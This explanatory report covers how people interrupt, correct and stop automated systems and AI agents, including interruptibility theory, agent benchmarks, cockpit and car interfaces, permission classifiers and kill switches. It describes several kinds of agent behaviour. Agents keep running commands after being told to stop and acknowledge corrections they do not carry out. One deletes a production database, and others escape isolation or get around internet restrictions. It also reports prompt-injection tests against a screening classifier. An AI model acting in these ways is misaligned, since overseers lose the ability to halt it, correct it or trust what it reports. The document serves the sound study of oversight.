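A machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its operator. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, a trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.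 By the same process, a robot could learn to disable its stop button, or to seek interruptions if they led to more reward than its work.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the *best* action available next.
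- **Sarsa:** the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the action the robot *actually takes* next.

The best action available outside the warehouse is to carry a box, so Q-learning's estimate of the value of a trip outside is about 1 however often the operator intervenes. Sarsa's estimate includes the shutdowns and is about 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong call a learning rule "safely interruptible" if the robot ends up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. They fixed Sarsa with a small change to its update rule, so that after an interruption it uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

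This protection has drawbacks. A robot that leaves interruptions out of its plans will keep walking into the rain, even if staying indoors would get more done. The proofs also require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the operator always stops it outside. The stop button must therefore sometimes have no effect early in training, and it approaches full reliability only as training continues indefinitely. Orseau and Armstrong add that scheduled interruptions may need a different solution, because a robot that someone switches off at 2 am every night should prepare for it.

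"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of estimates, can be made safe as easily. Most reinforcement learning for language models belongs to this family, so the proofs don't rule out a language model learning to avoid or seek interruptions during its training.

### Changing the task midway

A language model does not calculate payoffs the way the robot in the off-switch game does. Developers publish guidance on how far their models should defer to people, but only tests can show whether the models follow it. Most of these tests change the model's task instead of stopping it.

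Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models as they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. When a correction to the problem arrived late in the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 60%. In one problem, a jury scored each band from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the 0 to a 1. The model restated the correction, noted that it conflicted with the original problem, and went back and forth between the two. Wu and colleagues attributed roughly 80% of the errors after a correction to this kind of doubt in tests that interrupted the reasoning 30% of the way through.

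Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, worded as if the model had written it, saying that the model had verified the update came from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder ones. The models had evidently been able to read and use the correction, but had not treated it as more authoritative than the original text. The researchers tested mainly small models with public weights, because commercial services do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

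An agent also has to undo the effects of its earlier assumptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents *InterruptBench*, a test in which agents worked through 165 tasks on simulated websites. About 60% of the way through each task, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 38% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

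One agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a different starting point. The agent could acknowledge the message and still answer using the old starting point, because it had not changed the "From" field on the map. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would have thought the correction had worked.

These scores do not show how much harm the interruptions did, because each message contained information that the agent needed to succeed and never received in the comparison runs. To separate Opus's failures due to the interruption from those due to the difficulty of the task, we would also need runs in which the agent had the full request from the beginning.

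Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, made a closer comparison by pausing a coding agent partway through a job, saving its complete state and continuing from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after changing something relevant. They tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, making the change at nine different points in each. Every system did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the undisturbed run, it also succeeded after the change only 30% of the time.

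The drop partly reflects stricter marking, since an agent working under changed conditions also had to preserve valid work and recheck its information. Only three of the 12 kinds of change concerned what the user wanted, while the rest altered the code, the tools or the information available. On one of the three, in which a hidden requirement came to light, 13 of the 17 systems never succeeded in both runs, and the best system did so 16.2% of the time. These changes resemble real corrections more closely than a revised arithmetic problem does. In one case, the agent received a cancellation after its action had taken effect outside the workspace. It compensated for the effect but failed the check that it had preserved the rest of the work.

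Huang and colleagues also tried to help five of the systems. They told the agent that something had changed, let it look up the current state, and then removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the share of cases in which both runs succeeded by about 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that the earlier text was part of the difficulty. Letting the agents process more text after the change soon stopped helping.

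AI models can do better when their instructions change during a task. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 61 programming tasks. The models completed 40.3% when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. They implemented 77.3% of requests containing new information at the first attempt, but only 15.4% of stages that failed their checks became fully correct within two rounds of correction. Of the requirements that had been working, 11.4% failed a later check. In these tests, the agents generally took in the latest instruction but often failed to keep the earlier ones satisfied. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) also found that agents tended to forget requirements as feedback accumulated.

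Feng and colleagues sent each new request after the agent had finished its previous response, while Huang and colleagues made changes while the agent was still working. This difference in timing may partly explain why their results differ, and it gives operators a reason to save non-urgent corrections for natural breaks.

### Telling an agent to stop

An order to stop is simpler than a new requirement because the agent doesn't have to fit it into the task. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would obey such an order. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received a notice telling it to run no more commands. Munirathinam recorded separately whether the agent mentioned the notice and whether it stopped.

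| Model | Where the notice appeared | Mentioned it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | As a message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later trial | In the output of a command | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later trial | In the output of a command | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

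The first two rows distinguish missing an instruction from declining to follow it. When the notice was moved into the conversation, the agents noticed it every time, but they still ran about 2.5 more commands on average, finished the job, and only then mentioned that someone had asked them to stop. Delivering the message better would not have made these models stop.

A model may be right to ignore a notice in a command's output, because attackers also hide instructions there and developers train models to distrust them. That reason does not apply to a message in the conversation. However, only a few harmless, read-only commands remained, so the trial does not show whether the same models would have continued with destructive ones.

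Munirathinam also tested login notices that told agents not to use the server at all. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials, although it never stopped once it had begun work. Munirathinam concludes that requests work better before an agent starts than afterwards, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. It withdrew in only 11 of 20 trials at login and stopped in 16 of 20 during the task. With so few trials, the safest conclusion is that an agent's obedience at login does not predict its obedience during the task.

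In a further experiment with six models, the agents stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those were Gemini's. When the harness checked for the notice and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped. Munirathinam points out that the design guaranteed this, so the result confirms that the software worked but is not evidence about the models.

Agents can also fail to respond when someone merely suggests that they finish. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) describes coding agents that were briefly asked, just after passing one of their own tests, whether they would submit their work now. They answered "submit" in only 6–7% of the 439 cases. Usually they did not reply and went straight to another check. In 61–72% of the cases where they continued, the work was already good enough to pass the final tests. The agents were not disobeying, because nobody had ordered them to stop, but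 an operator should not expect an agent to pause just because it is asked whether it is finished.

Other experiments have found that some models resist being shut down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that this resistance is less common in realistic, harmless scenarios than in dilemmas that researchers construct to provoke it.

Most of the models in the stopping trials are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. *SWE-Shift* includes some of the strongest, but its agents always had to complete a task after the change, so its scores cannot show whether those models would obey a plain order to stop.

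### From a short test to a long session

Munirathinam's agents had run only one or two commands when the notice arrived. Real sessions can last hundreds of steps. Context compaction can remove instructions during a long session, as it probably did with Summer Yue's, but instructions can also lose their effect while they are still in the context.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models obey prohibitions less as a conversation grows longer but continue to follow requirements. By the 13th turn of an ordinary debugging session, Mistral Large 3 still included a required incident number in every response, but broke a rule against bullet points in 63% of them. Gemma 4 31B, another model tested, followed the rule throughout. A supervisor who saw the incident number each time might reasonably assume the model was following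 all its instructions. Two well-known tests of agent security last only one to three turns, so they would not have revealed the problem.

A model may keep following a rule against deleting files more reliably than one against bullet points, which are harmless. Still, "do not delete anything until I say so" is also a prohibition, and users tend to state such rules at the beginning of a conversation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) reports that a stronger model does not remove the problem. Its design stores the position of an obstacle outside the conversation and checks the robot's route before the arm moves. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes storing safety rules separately, showing the model the relevant ones again when a task resumes, and checking each action before it takes effect.

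A newly typed "stop" has an advantage over a rule from the start of the session because it is the latest text the model reads. The evidence that agents follow early prohibitions less over time therefore does not show that they ignore new orders to stop in long sessions. But if the user stops only one part of the work, that order becomes an old prohibition as the rest continues, and the agent may become less likely to follow it.

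Short tests are therefore more informative when a model fails than when it passes. A model that reads "stop" two commands into a task and carries on is unlikely to obey after two hundred. A model that stops every time has been tested only under favourable conditions, with a single clear notice and no other work in progress.

Real tools also make it harder to tell the model accurately that the user has stopped it. In a test, the researcher chooses the exact words of the notice, but in a working harness a stop can coincide with running tools, retries, open approval requests and helper agents. Joshi describes a case in which the user's stop closes an open approval request and the harness reports this to the model as "denied, do not retry". The model then has a record that the user refused one action, but not that the user wanted all the work to stop. When the session resumes, even a model that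 obeys every instruction it receives could go on to the next action.

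## Interface designs that help people regain control, and how they were tested

Researchers have tested several ways of making automation easier to override, mostly in simulator experiments where people use either the ordinary interface or one with a new display or control. In the past two years, AI developers have added features to agents for the same purpose, but they have published few trials of them. Each design helps with particular steps of an override, so one that helps an operator notice a problem may not help them stop it in time.

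### Displays that announce mode changes

In the Boeing 747-400 experiment, a green box marked each new mode for ten seconds, but pilots did not look at about a third of the changes. A small box is easy to miss because people see fine detail only near the centre of their vision. In *Peripheral Visual Feedback*, Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested two signals that pilots could notice at the edge of their vision. With these signals, pilots in a simulator detected more uncommanded mode changes and responded faster than with the standard display. The signals did not interfere with other visual tasks any more than the standard display did.

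In *Good Vibrations*, Sklar and Sarter (1999) signalled unexpected mode changes to pilots with a visual cue, a vibration or both. The pilots detected more changes and responded faster when the signal included a vibration, even if they were busy with a visual task.

A pilot who feels a vibration still has to look at the display to find out what has changed. Vibration also adds to the many signals already in a cockpit, including a control column that shakes to warn of a stall. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that signals can mask one another, and advise designers to spread them across the senses and give each a quality no other signal shares. They drew their advice from 120 articles and revised it after 21 practitioners used it to evaluate existing products. That evaluation tested whether designers could apply the advice, but did not measure whether operators notice more when designers follow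 it.

Noticing a mode change isn't enough if the operator doesn't know what the mode does. Most of the pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" in the 747 experiment did nothing about it. In the NASA report *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, Feary and colleagues (1998) tested a display they had built to describe what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. Three groups of airline pilots flew a complete simulated flight. One group had extra training in how the automation controls climbs and descents, another had the same training and the new display, and the third had neither. Training improved performance, and adding the display improved it more. The further improvement is good evidence for the display, but no group used the display without the training, so it may not help pilots who lack that training.

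### Feeling what the automation is doing

At Nagoya the first officer was pushing against autopilots that were moving a surface he could not see. Airbus fixed this by making the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard. Another approach, haptic shared control, keeps the automation engaged and has it act through the control the person is holding. In a car, a motor turns the steering wheel, so the driver can feel where the system is steering and either go along with it or push back. This helps the driver notice what the system is doing, and the driver is already holding the control needed to correct it.

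In *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) tested a haptic steering wheel on 11 people in a driving simulator. With the wheel's help, they followed the lane at least 30% more accurately and needed 29% less visual attention than when steering unaided. They also responded 18 milliseconds faster to a sound, too small a gain to matter much on the road.

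In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) tested how people steer after a system that guides their driving switches off. The 32 participants drove with no guidance, with continuous guidance at two strengths, and with two systems that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the middle of the lane. Near the end of each drive, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning. While the systems were on, all four prevented large errors, and continuous guidance produced the most accurate steering. But drivers who had been using continuous guidance steered worse for a short time after it stopped. The systems that acted only outside the half-metre band had no such aftereffect.

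Neither experiment compared shared control with a system that disconnects when the driver resists it. Unlike shared control, a clean disconnection ends the conflict, but it leaves the person to do everything and may go unnoticed, as it did over Moscow in 1991. Force feedback also lets people feel only the actions that pass through the control they are holding. A pilot holding the column at Nagoya could feel that it was heavy but not how far the stabiliser had moved.

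### Warning people in stages

When an automated car suddenly needs its driver to take over, the driver has little time to look around. In *Take Over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) asked drivers to take over either five or seven seconds before the car reached the limit of what it could handle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the takeover less well.

An early warning can help the driver prepare to take over. In *Priming Drivers Before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars*, van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen (2017) had people use a phone while a simulated car drove itself. People who heard a warning sound well before the request to take over looked at the road more before the handover and put the phone task aside sooner than those who heard only the request. A sound with quickening pulses seemed especially promising because it conveyed growing urgency.

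Designers can also continuously show how well the automation is performing. In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs*, Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested such a display with 59 drivers. Drivers who had it took control faster when needed, even though they spent less time watching the road. They also trusted the car less, which was reasonable because its ability to drive varied.

All of these warnings require the automation to detect that it is approaching a limit. Some autopilots could do this, such as those that silently compensate for ice on a wing until they no longer can. But Degani's cruise control was well within its limits when it sped up on the exit ramp. A system that is working as designed usually cannot detect that its operator wants something else, so it cannot warn of the conflict. Staged warnings therefore suit takeovers that the machine requests better than overrides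 that the operator has to start.

### Physical controls and touchscreens

An operator can find a knob by feel and read its setting from its position, but has to look at a touchscreen to use it and often has to go through a menu first. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue that touchscreens weaken people's ability to understand automated systems and intervene in them. They acknowledge that the position of an ordinary switch becomes misleading once the automation changes the setting.

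One proposal is to put motors in switches, so that the control moves when the system changes state. A light switch would flip when a timer turned the light off, and the user could flip it back. A button that connects a generator to the power grid would become easier to press as the generator came into step with the grid. In a chemical plant, a cover over the emergency stop would open when conditions became unstable. Some existing machines work similarly. Sliders on sound-mixing desks move when the desk changes a level, and the throttle levers on Boeing airliners move when the autothrottle changes the thrust. The levers on the Airbus A320 and its successors stay where the pilot put them.

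The motorised switches are a concept with early prototypes, and Goedicke and colleagues have not yet tested whether they make it easier to regain control. One proposed button retracts when the system judges it unsafe to press, such as a convertible's roof control when the car is moving. This protects people from their own mistakes, but it could make overriding harder, because the operator would lose the control needed to correct the system when it is wrong.

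In 2022, the Swedish car magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed four everyday tasks, such as changing the radio station and the cabin temperature, at 110 kilometres per hour. In a 2005 Volvo with buttons, they took ten seconds, during which the car travelled about 300 metres. In the worst touchscreen car, they took about 45 seconds and nearly 1,400 metres. The best touchscreen cars needed only about 14 seconds, so menu layout caused much of the delay. The test covered only routine adjustments, and the cars differed in more than their controls.

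Goedicke and colleagues cite the collision of the USS John S. McCain as an example of the harm touchscreens can do. They are right that the interface contributed, since the helmsman had no obvious sign that steering had moved to the next console. But the NTSB put most of the blame on poor training and procedures, so the case does not show that physical controls alone would have prevented the collision.

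### Plans, pauses and corrections for AI agents

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines most of the controls that designers have proposed for AI agents. The agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or accept the plan. No step begins until the user accepts. If the agent later needs a new plan, it has to get approval again.

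If an agent shows its plan before acting, the user can redirect it before it does anything that needs repair. For example, if a user asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent plans to search Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger can change that step. Reading the plan takes time, but Mozannar and colleagues expect users to recover that time by having less to correct later.

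An earlier tool, *Cocoa*, had a similar plan editor for scientific research. In its designers' lab study with 16 researchers, it made the agent easier to steer than a strong chat interface did, without being harder to use. This supports editable plans, although steering a literature search is less demanding than catching a dangerous step. People in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment accepted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. A plan also omits most individual actions. At PocketOS, a plan would not have listed the deletion of the production database, because the agent decided on it after running into a problem.

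In Magentic-UI, the user can pause the agent at any time. The agent's web browser appears inside the window, and the user can take it over to choose a different seat or fill in a payment form. The agent gives up control immediately, and a notice tells users that they are in control and asks them to inform the agent of any changes they make. This guards against the agent resuming with outdated information about what the user has done, a problem familiar to cockpit designers.

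When Microsoft announced the system in May 2025, it reported a test in which another AI model played the user and had extra information about each task. With this simulated user's help, the agent's success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The result shows that the agent could use help, but some of the gain must have come from the extra information, and the test does not show whether a real person would notice when to step in.

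Commercial products let users correct a task without stopping it. OpenAI introduced an "update" button in November 2025 that lets users add details while ChatGPT works on a long research query, without losing progress, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Says Users Can Now Interrupt Long-Running Queries and Add New Context*. However, *InterruptBench* showed that an agent can acknowledge a correction and still answer based on the old assumptions. Pausing has an advantage here because the user can check that the correction has taken effect before work continues.

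Users can't pause an agent they aren't watching. OpenAI has built a monitor for long sessions that examines the whole series of actions, pauses the session when something looks wrong and asks the user whether to continue. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. A test on known bad cases can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

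### Approval fatigue

An approval step can prevent even a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, but only if someone reads the request. People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the best-known figure, that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so users' settings are more revealing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or another language, which amounts to allowing almost anything. 62% of users had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line actions.

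Reading every request seems pointless because it rarely stops a dangerous command and it interrupts other work. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would have to answer about 7,350 requests for each dangerous command they stopped.

The testers refused less often as a session went on, but research on computer security warnings provides better evidence that repetition itself reduces attention. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply by the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warnings kept changing their appearance. The experiment measured attention and did not test whether people made better decisions.

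People heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about a website's security certificate. Certificate problems are often harmless, so users had probably learned that those warnings seldom mattered. Browser warnings differ from an AI agent's requests for permission, but these results suggest that people can stay attentive to requests that are usually important.

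Several products therefore ask for approval only when an action could have serious consequences. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, while scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button can have many different effects, so a separate AI model judges each click and decides whether to ask the user. The agent also needs permission to visit websites outside a list the user has set. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes a simpler rule for its business agents, which need approval by default for actions that change data. The agent's builder can change this default, so the protection depends on the builder's choice, as it depended on the engineers' choice with Kiro.

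If a system requests approval less often, the user won't see a dangerous action that it has mislabelled as harmless. Researchers could test whether this risk is worth taking by showing one group every request and another only the consequential ones, with the same dangerous command hidden in both. The evidence so far favours fewer requests, but it is indirect.

### Letting software do the screening

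Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces the person at most approval steps with a second AI model, called a classifier. The classifier checks every action before it runs, except those that only read information or edit files inside the project. A fast first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the blocked actions and releases those it classifies as safe.

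The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get a bad action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and has to look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

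The strongest evidence in favour comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers, because Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands. It blocked 937, including 800 that the testers missed. The testers refused 143, including six that the classifier missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The classifier's performance did not change with the length of the session.

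Auto mode may encourage people to leave agents running for longer, which creates more opportunities for harm. But the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers let through 86%. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for more of them to take effect than with the testers deciding.

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those that had previously succeeded. In a test by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode.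 That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it.

The first evidence against screening comes from Anthropic's own results on real mistakes. The company collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), for example, is not consent to erase the PR's history.

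This is a serious weakness for overriding, because the approval step is meant to find out what the operator wants. An attentive person knows that without inferring it from the conversation. Anthropic says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and recommends that they keep doing so for important changes to live systems. The testers were a low standard for comparison, and no comparable experiment has measured how well a careful engineer does on a familiar project.

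Screening also blocks harmless actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, or about 40. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones, and the classifier would catch about eight of them, so most blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable if the agent finds another way to do the job, but it would be a nuisance if a person had to deal with every block.

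Bainbridge's argument applies here too. Once the classifier handles routine decisions, people see only the rare difficult ones, and they know less about what the agent has been doing. The evidence still supports screening for users who would otherwise approve everything, but it may leave people who actually read the requests worse off.

### Permission limits and undo

Fixed limits in the harness do not depend on a classifier's judgement, which can be wrong. A sandbox can keep an agent away from files outside its project, and a password with narrow permissions can prevent it from deleting a database. These limits help the operator before any override is necessary. The best evidence that they can work is Khan's gate, which blocked every measured violation among the actions routed through it.

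Sandboxes take effort to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring, and that tasks requiring access to the network or the rest of the computer break a sandbox's isolation. Users who find the restrictions inconvenient loosen them, for example with broad permission rules in Claude Code. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on and restores them when the user switches to another mode. This is safer, but users have to remember that the same rule has different effects in different modes.

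Undo helps with repair, the last step of an override. Patil and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code that will produce it. They propose letting agents act first and letting users reverse the action if they dislike the outcome. For irreversible actions, they suggest limiting the possible damage in advance. Railway's 48-hour delay before deleting a storage volume follows the same reasoning. "Undo send" in email services uses a shorter delay and works because the message has not yet left.

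Auto mode allows edits inside a project without a check because they can be undone. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files in version control, so they can review and reverse an edit afterwards. But version control protects only the work that a programmer has saved to it, and some commands discard everything else. Anthropic therefore began showing the classifier whether there is unsaved work before it decides whether to allow such a command. The support for undo comes from arguments like these and from incidents such as Lemkin's, where a rollback recovered a database that the agent had said was gone.

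### Out-of-band stops

An out-of-band stop works even when the model ignores its instructions, but its speed depends on where in the system it acts. T-Systems, a German IT company, documents a platform where cancelling an agent sets a flag. The agent's workflow checks the flag before starting the next step, so a step already in progress continues. Administrators have a page listing every running agent, with a "Force Stop" button beside each one and a "Stop All" button for emergencies. A page like this helps people find the right control, which Summer Yue lost valuable time looking for.

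Stopping an agent may not keep it stopped. ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their IT departments, tells administrators to deactivate the agent's trigger as well, or the next triggering event will start it again. Cruise control also keeps its set speed stored after the driver brakes, but it doesn't resume until the driver presses a button.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a much larger stop control, which the company announced on 9 November 2026. It covers all the models running in OpenAI's research systems, and the company expects it to halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

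*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a research job. Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the job sends with every request to a model. Before the model answers, the software running it checks that the job still has permission. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room withdraws that permission and the model produces nothing more for the job. The stop takes effect after a delay because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

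OpenAI put the stop where jobs obtain model output because nearly all jobs do this in the same few ways, which are easier to control. Researchers constantly write and change the code for their own experiments, so a stop built into that code could easily break. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests. That is a safe response to sabotage, but a fault in this one service could halt OpenAI's research.

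Control Room stops new output but does not reverse anything. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already started a command that deletes files in a loop, cutting off the model would not end the loop. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un „buton de oprire de urgență” pentru inteligența artificială* notes that the system does not guarantee that completed actions will be reversed. The 35-second shutdown also takes almost four times as long as the deletion at PocketOS did.

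The measured stopping time also leaves out the time people take to decide to stop. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts an incident in September, before the announcement, when an agent in training escaped its isolated environment to consult an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. A faster stop would have saved very little of that time unless someone had also decided sooner.

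Stopping work on a large scale is also costly. CIOL reports that in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around restrictions on internet access and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. It says meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delays to its research.

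Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can also quickly withdraw the models that customers use, but Diario TI notes that the company has not said how long this takes and that nobody outside it has verified the 35-second figure.

### Which designs have trials behind them

The designs differ widely in how well anyone has tested them:

| Design | Step it helps with | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
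| Mode signals at the edge of vision or by vibration | Noticing | Controlled simulator trials with pilots |
| Display of the aircraft's behaviour | Understanding | Controlled simulator trial, combined with training |
| Haptic shared control | Noticing, using the right control | Controlled driving-simulator trials, 11 and 32 people |
| Staged warnings | Deciding, acting in time | Controlled driving-simulator trials |
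| Editable plans | Deciding, redirecting | One lab comparison with 16 people |
| Automatic screening | Deciding | Direct comparison with 1,053 testers, run by the vendor |
| Physical controls that move | Understanding, using the right control | Argument and prototypes |
| Fewer approval requests | Deciding | Argument, with indirect support from browser warnings |
| Pausing and editing a running task | Using the right control, redirecting | Vendors' descriptions and a test with simulated users |
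| Permission limits in the harness | Preventing the conflict | Software tests, including Khan's |
| Undo | Repair | Argument and incidents |
| Out-of-band stops | Acting in time | Vendors' descriptions and small software tests |

The designs in the last rows need different kinds of trials. Engineers can test the software to establish that a stop button blocks further actions, but only a trial with people can show whether operators will find the button and press it soon enough. The aviation and driving experiments measured people carefully, but mostly in simulators, and the systems they used were simpler than an AI agent.

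## Laws, standards and developers' rules: who has the last word

The law requires aircraft manufacturers to give pilots a quick way to disconnect the autopilot, regardless of trial results. Such rules reflect what regulators concluded from accidents and years of service. They also determine whether the operator, the builder or the machine prevails when they conflict.

### The autopilot rule

The US rule for autopilots on large airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, dates from 2006 and grew partly out of the crash at Nagoya. It binds the manufacturer, which must satisfy the FAA before it can sell the design. Each pilot must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel and another for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers, so that a pilot can disengage either system without letting go of the wheel or levers. The manufacturer must also assess what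 would happen if disengagement failed.

Several clauses address problems that crews had already encountered. The display must show the current mode, armed modes and mode changes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, and an automatic mode change can easily make it misleading. Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers against the automation without excessive force, and doing so must not create a hazard. That clause might not cover the accident in Tahiti, because the danger there arose when the lever slipped from the pilot's grip.

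Another clause forbids hazardous loads and hazardous deviations from the flight path in "fault-free operation" as well as after a malfunction. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a dangerous autopilot by showing that it performed as designed. But the clause assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time". Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS. In the 747 experiment, pilots left about a third of mode changes unchecked for 20 seconds. A dangerous design can pass if the manufacturer and the FAA expect pilots to react sooner than they do.

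### Rules for automated driving

Carmakers in Europe, Japan and many other countries follow vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers assistance systems that require the driver to keep watching the road.

Under Regulation 157, the driver can override the system by steering or braking. Steering must exceed a threshold of force and duration, so an accidental knock does not override the system. After asking the driver to take over, the system keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it stops the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed 25.7 seconds to take over, so some drivers would take longer than ten seconds, but the car would still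 be under control.

If the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, the regulation allows it to reduce or suppress that input. The system may also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre is over. The car must record activations, overrides and takeover requests so that investigators can later work out whether the person or the system was driving.

Regulation 171 leaves the driver responsible throughout. The system must yield to the driver's inputs, check that the driver is engaged and give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver is not. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from describing the system in ways that mislead customers about what it can do. Since many drivers in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's survey overestimated what their cars could do, this ban may matter as much as the technical requirements.

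### Europe's oversight duty for AI

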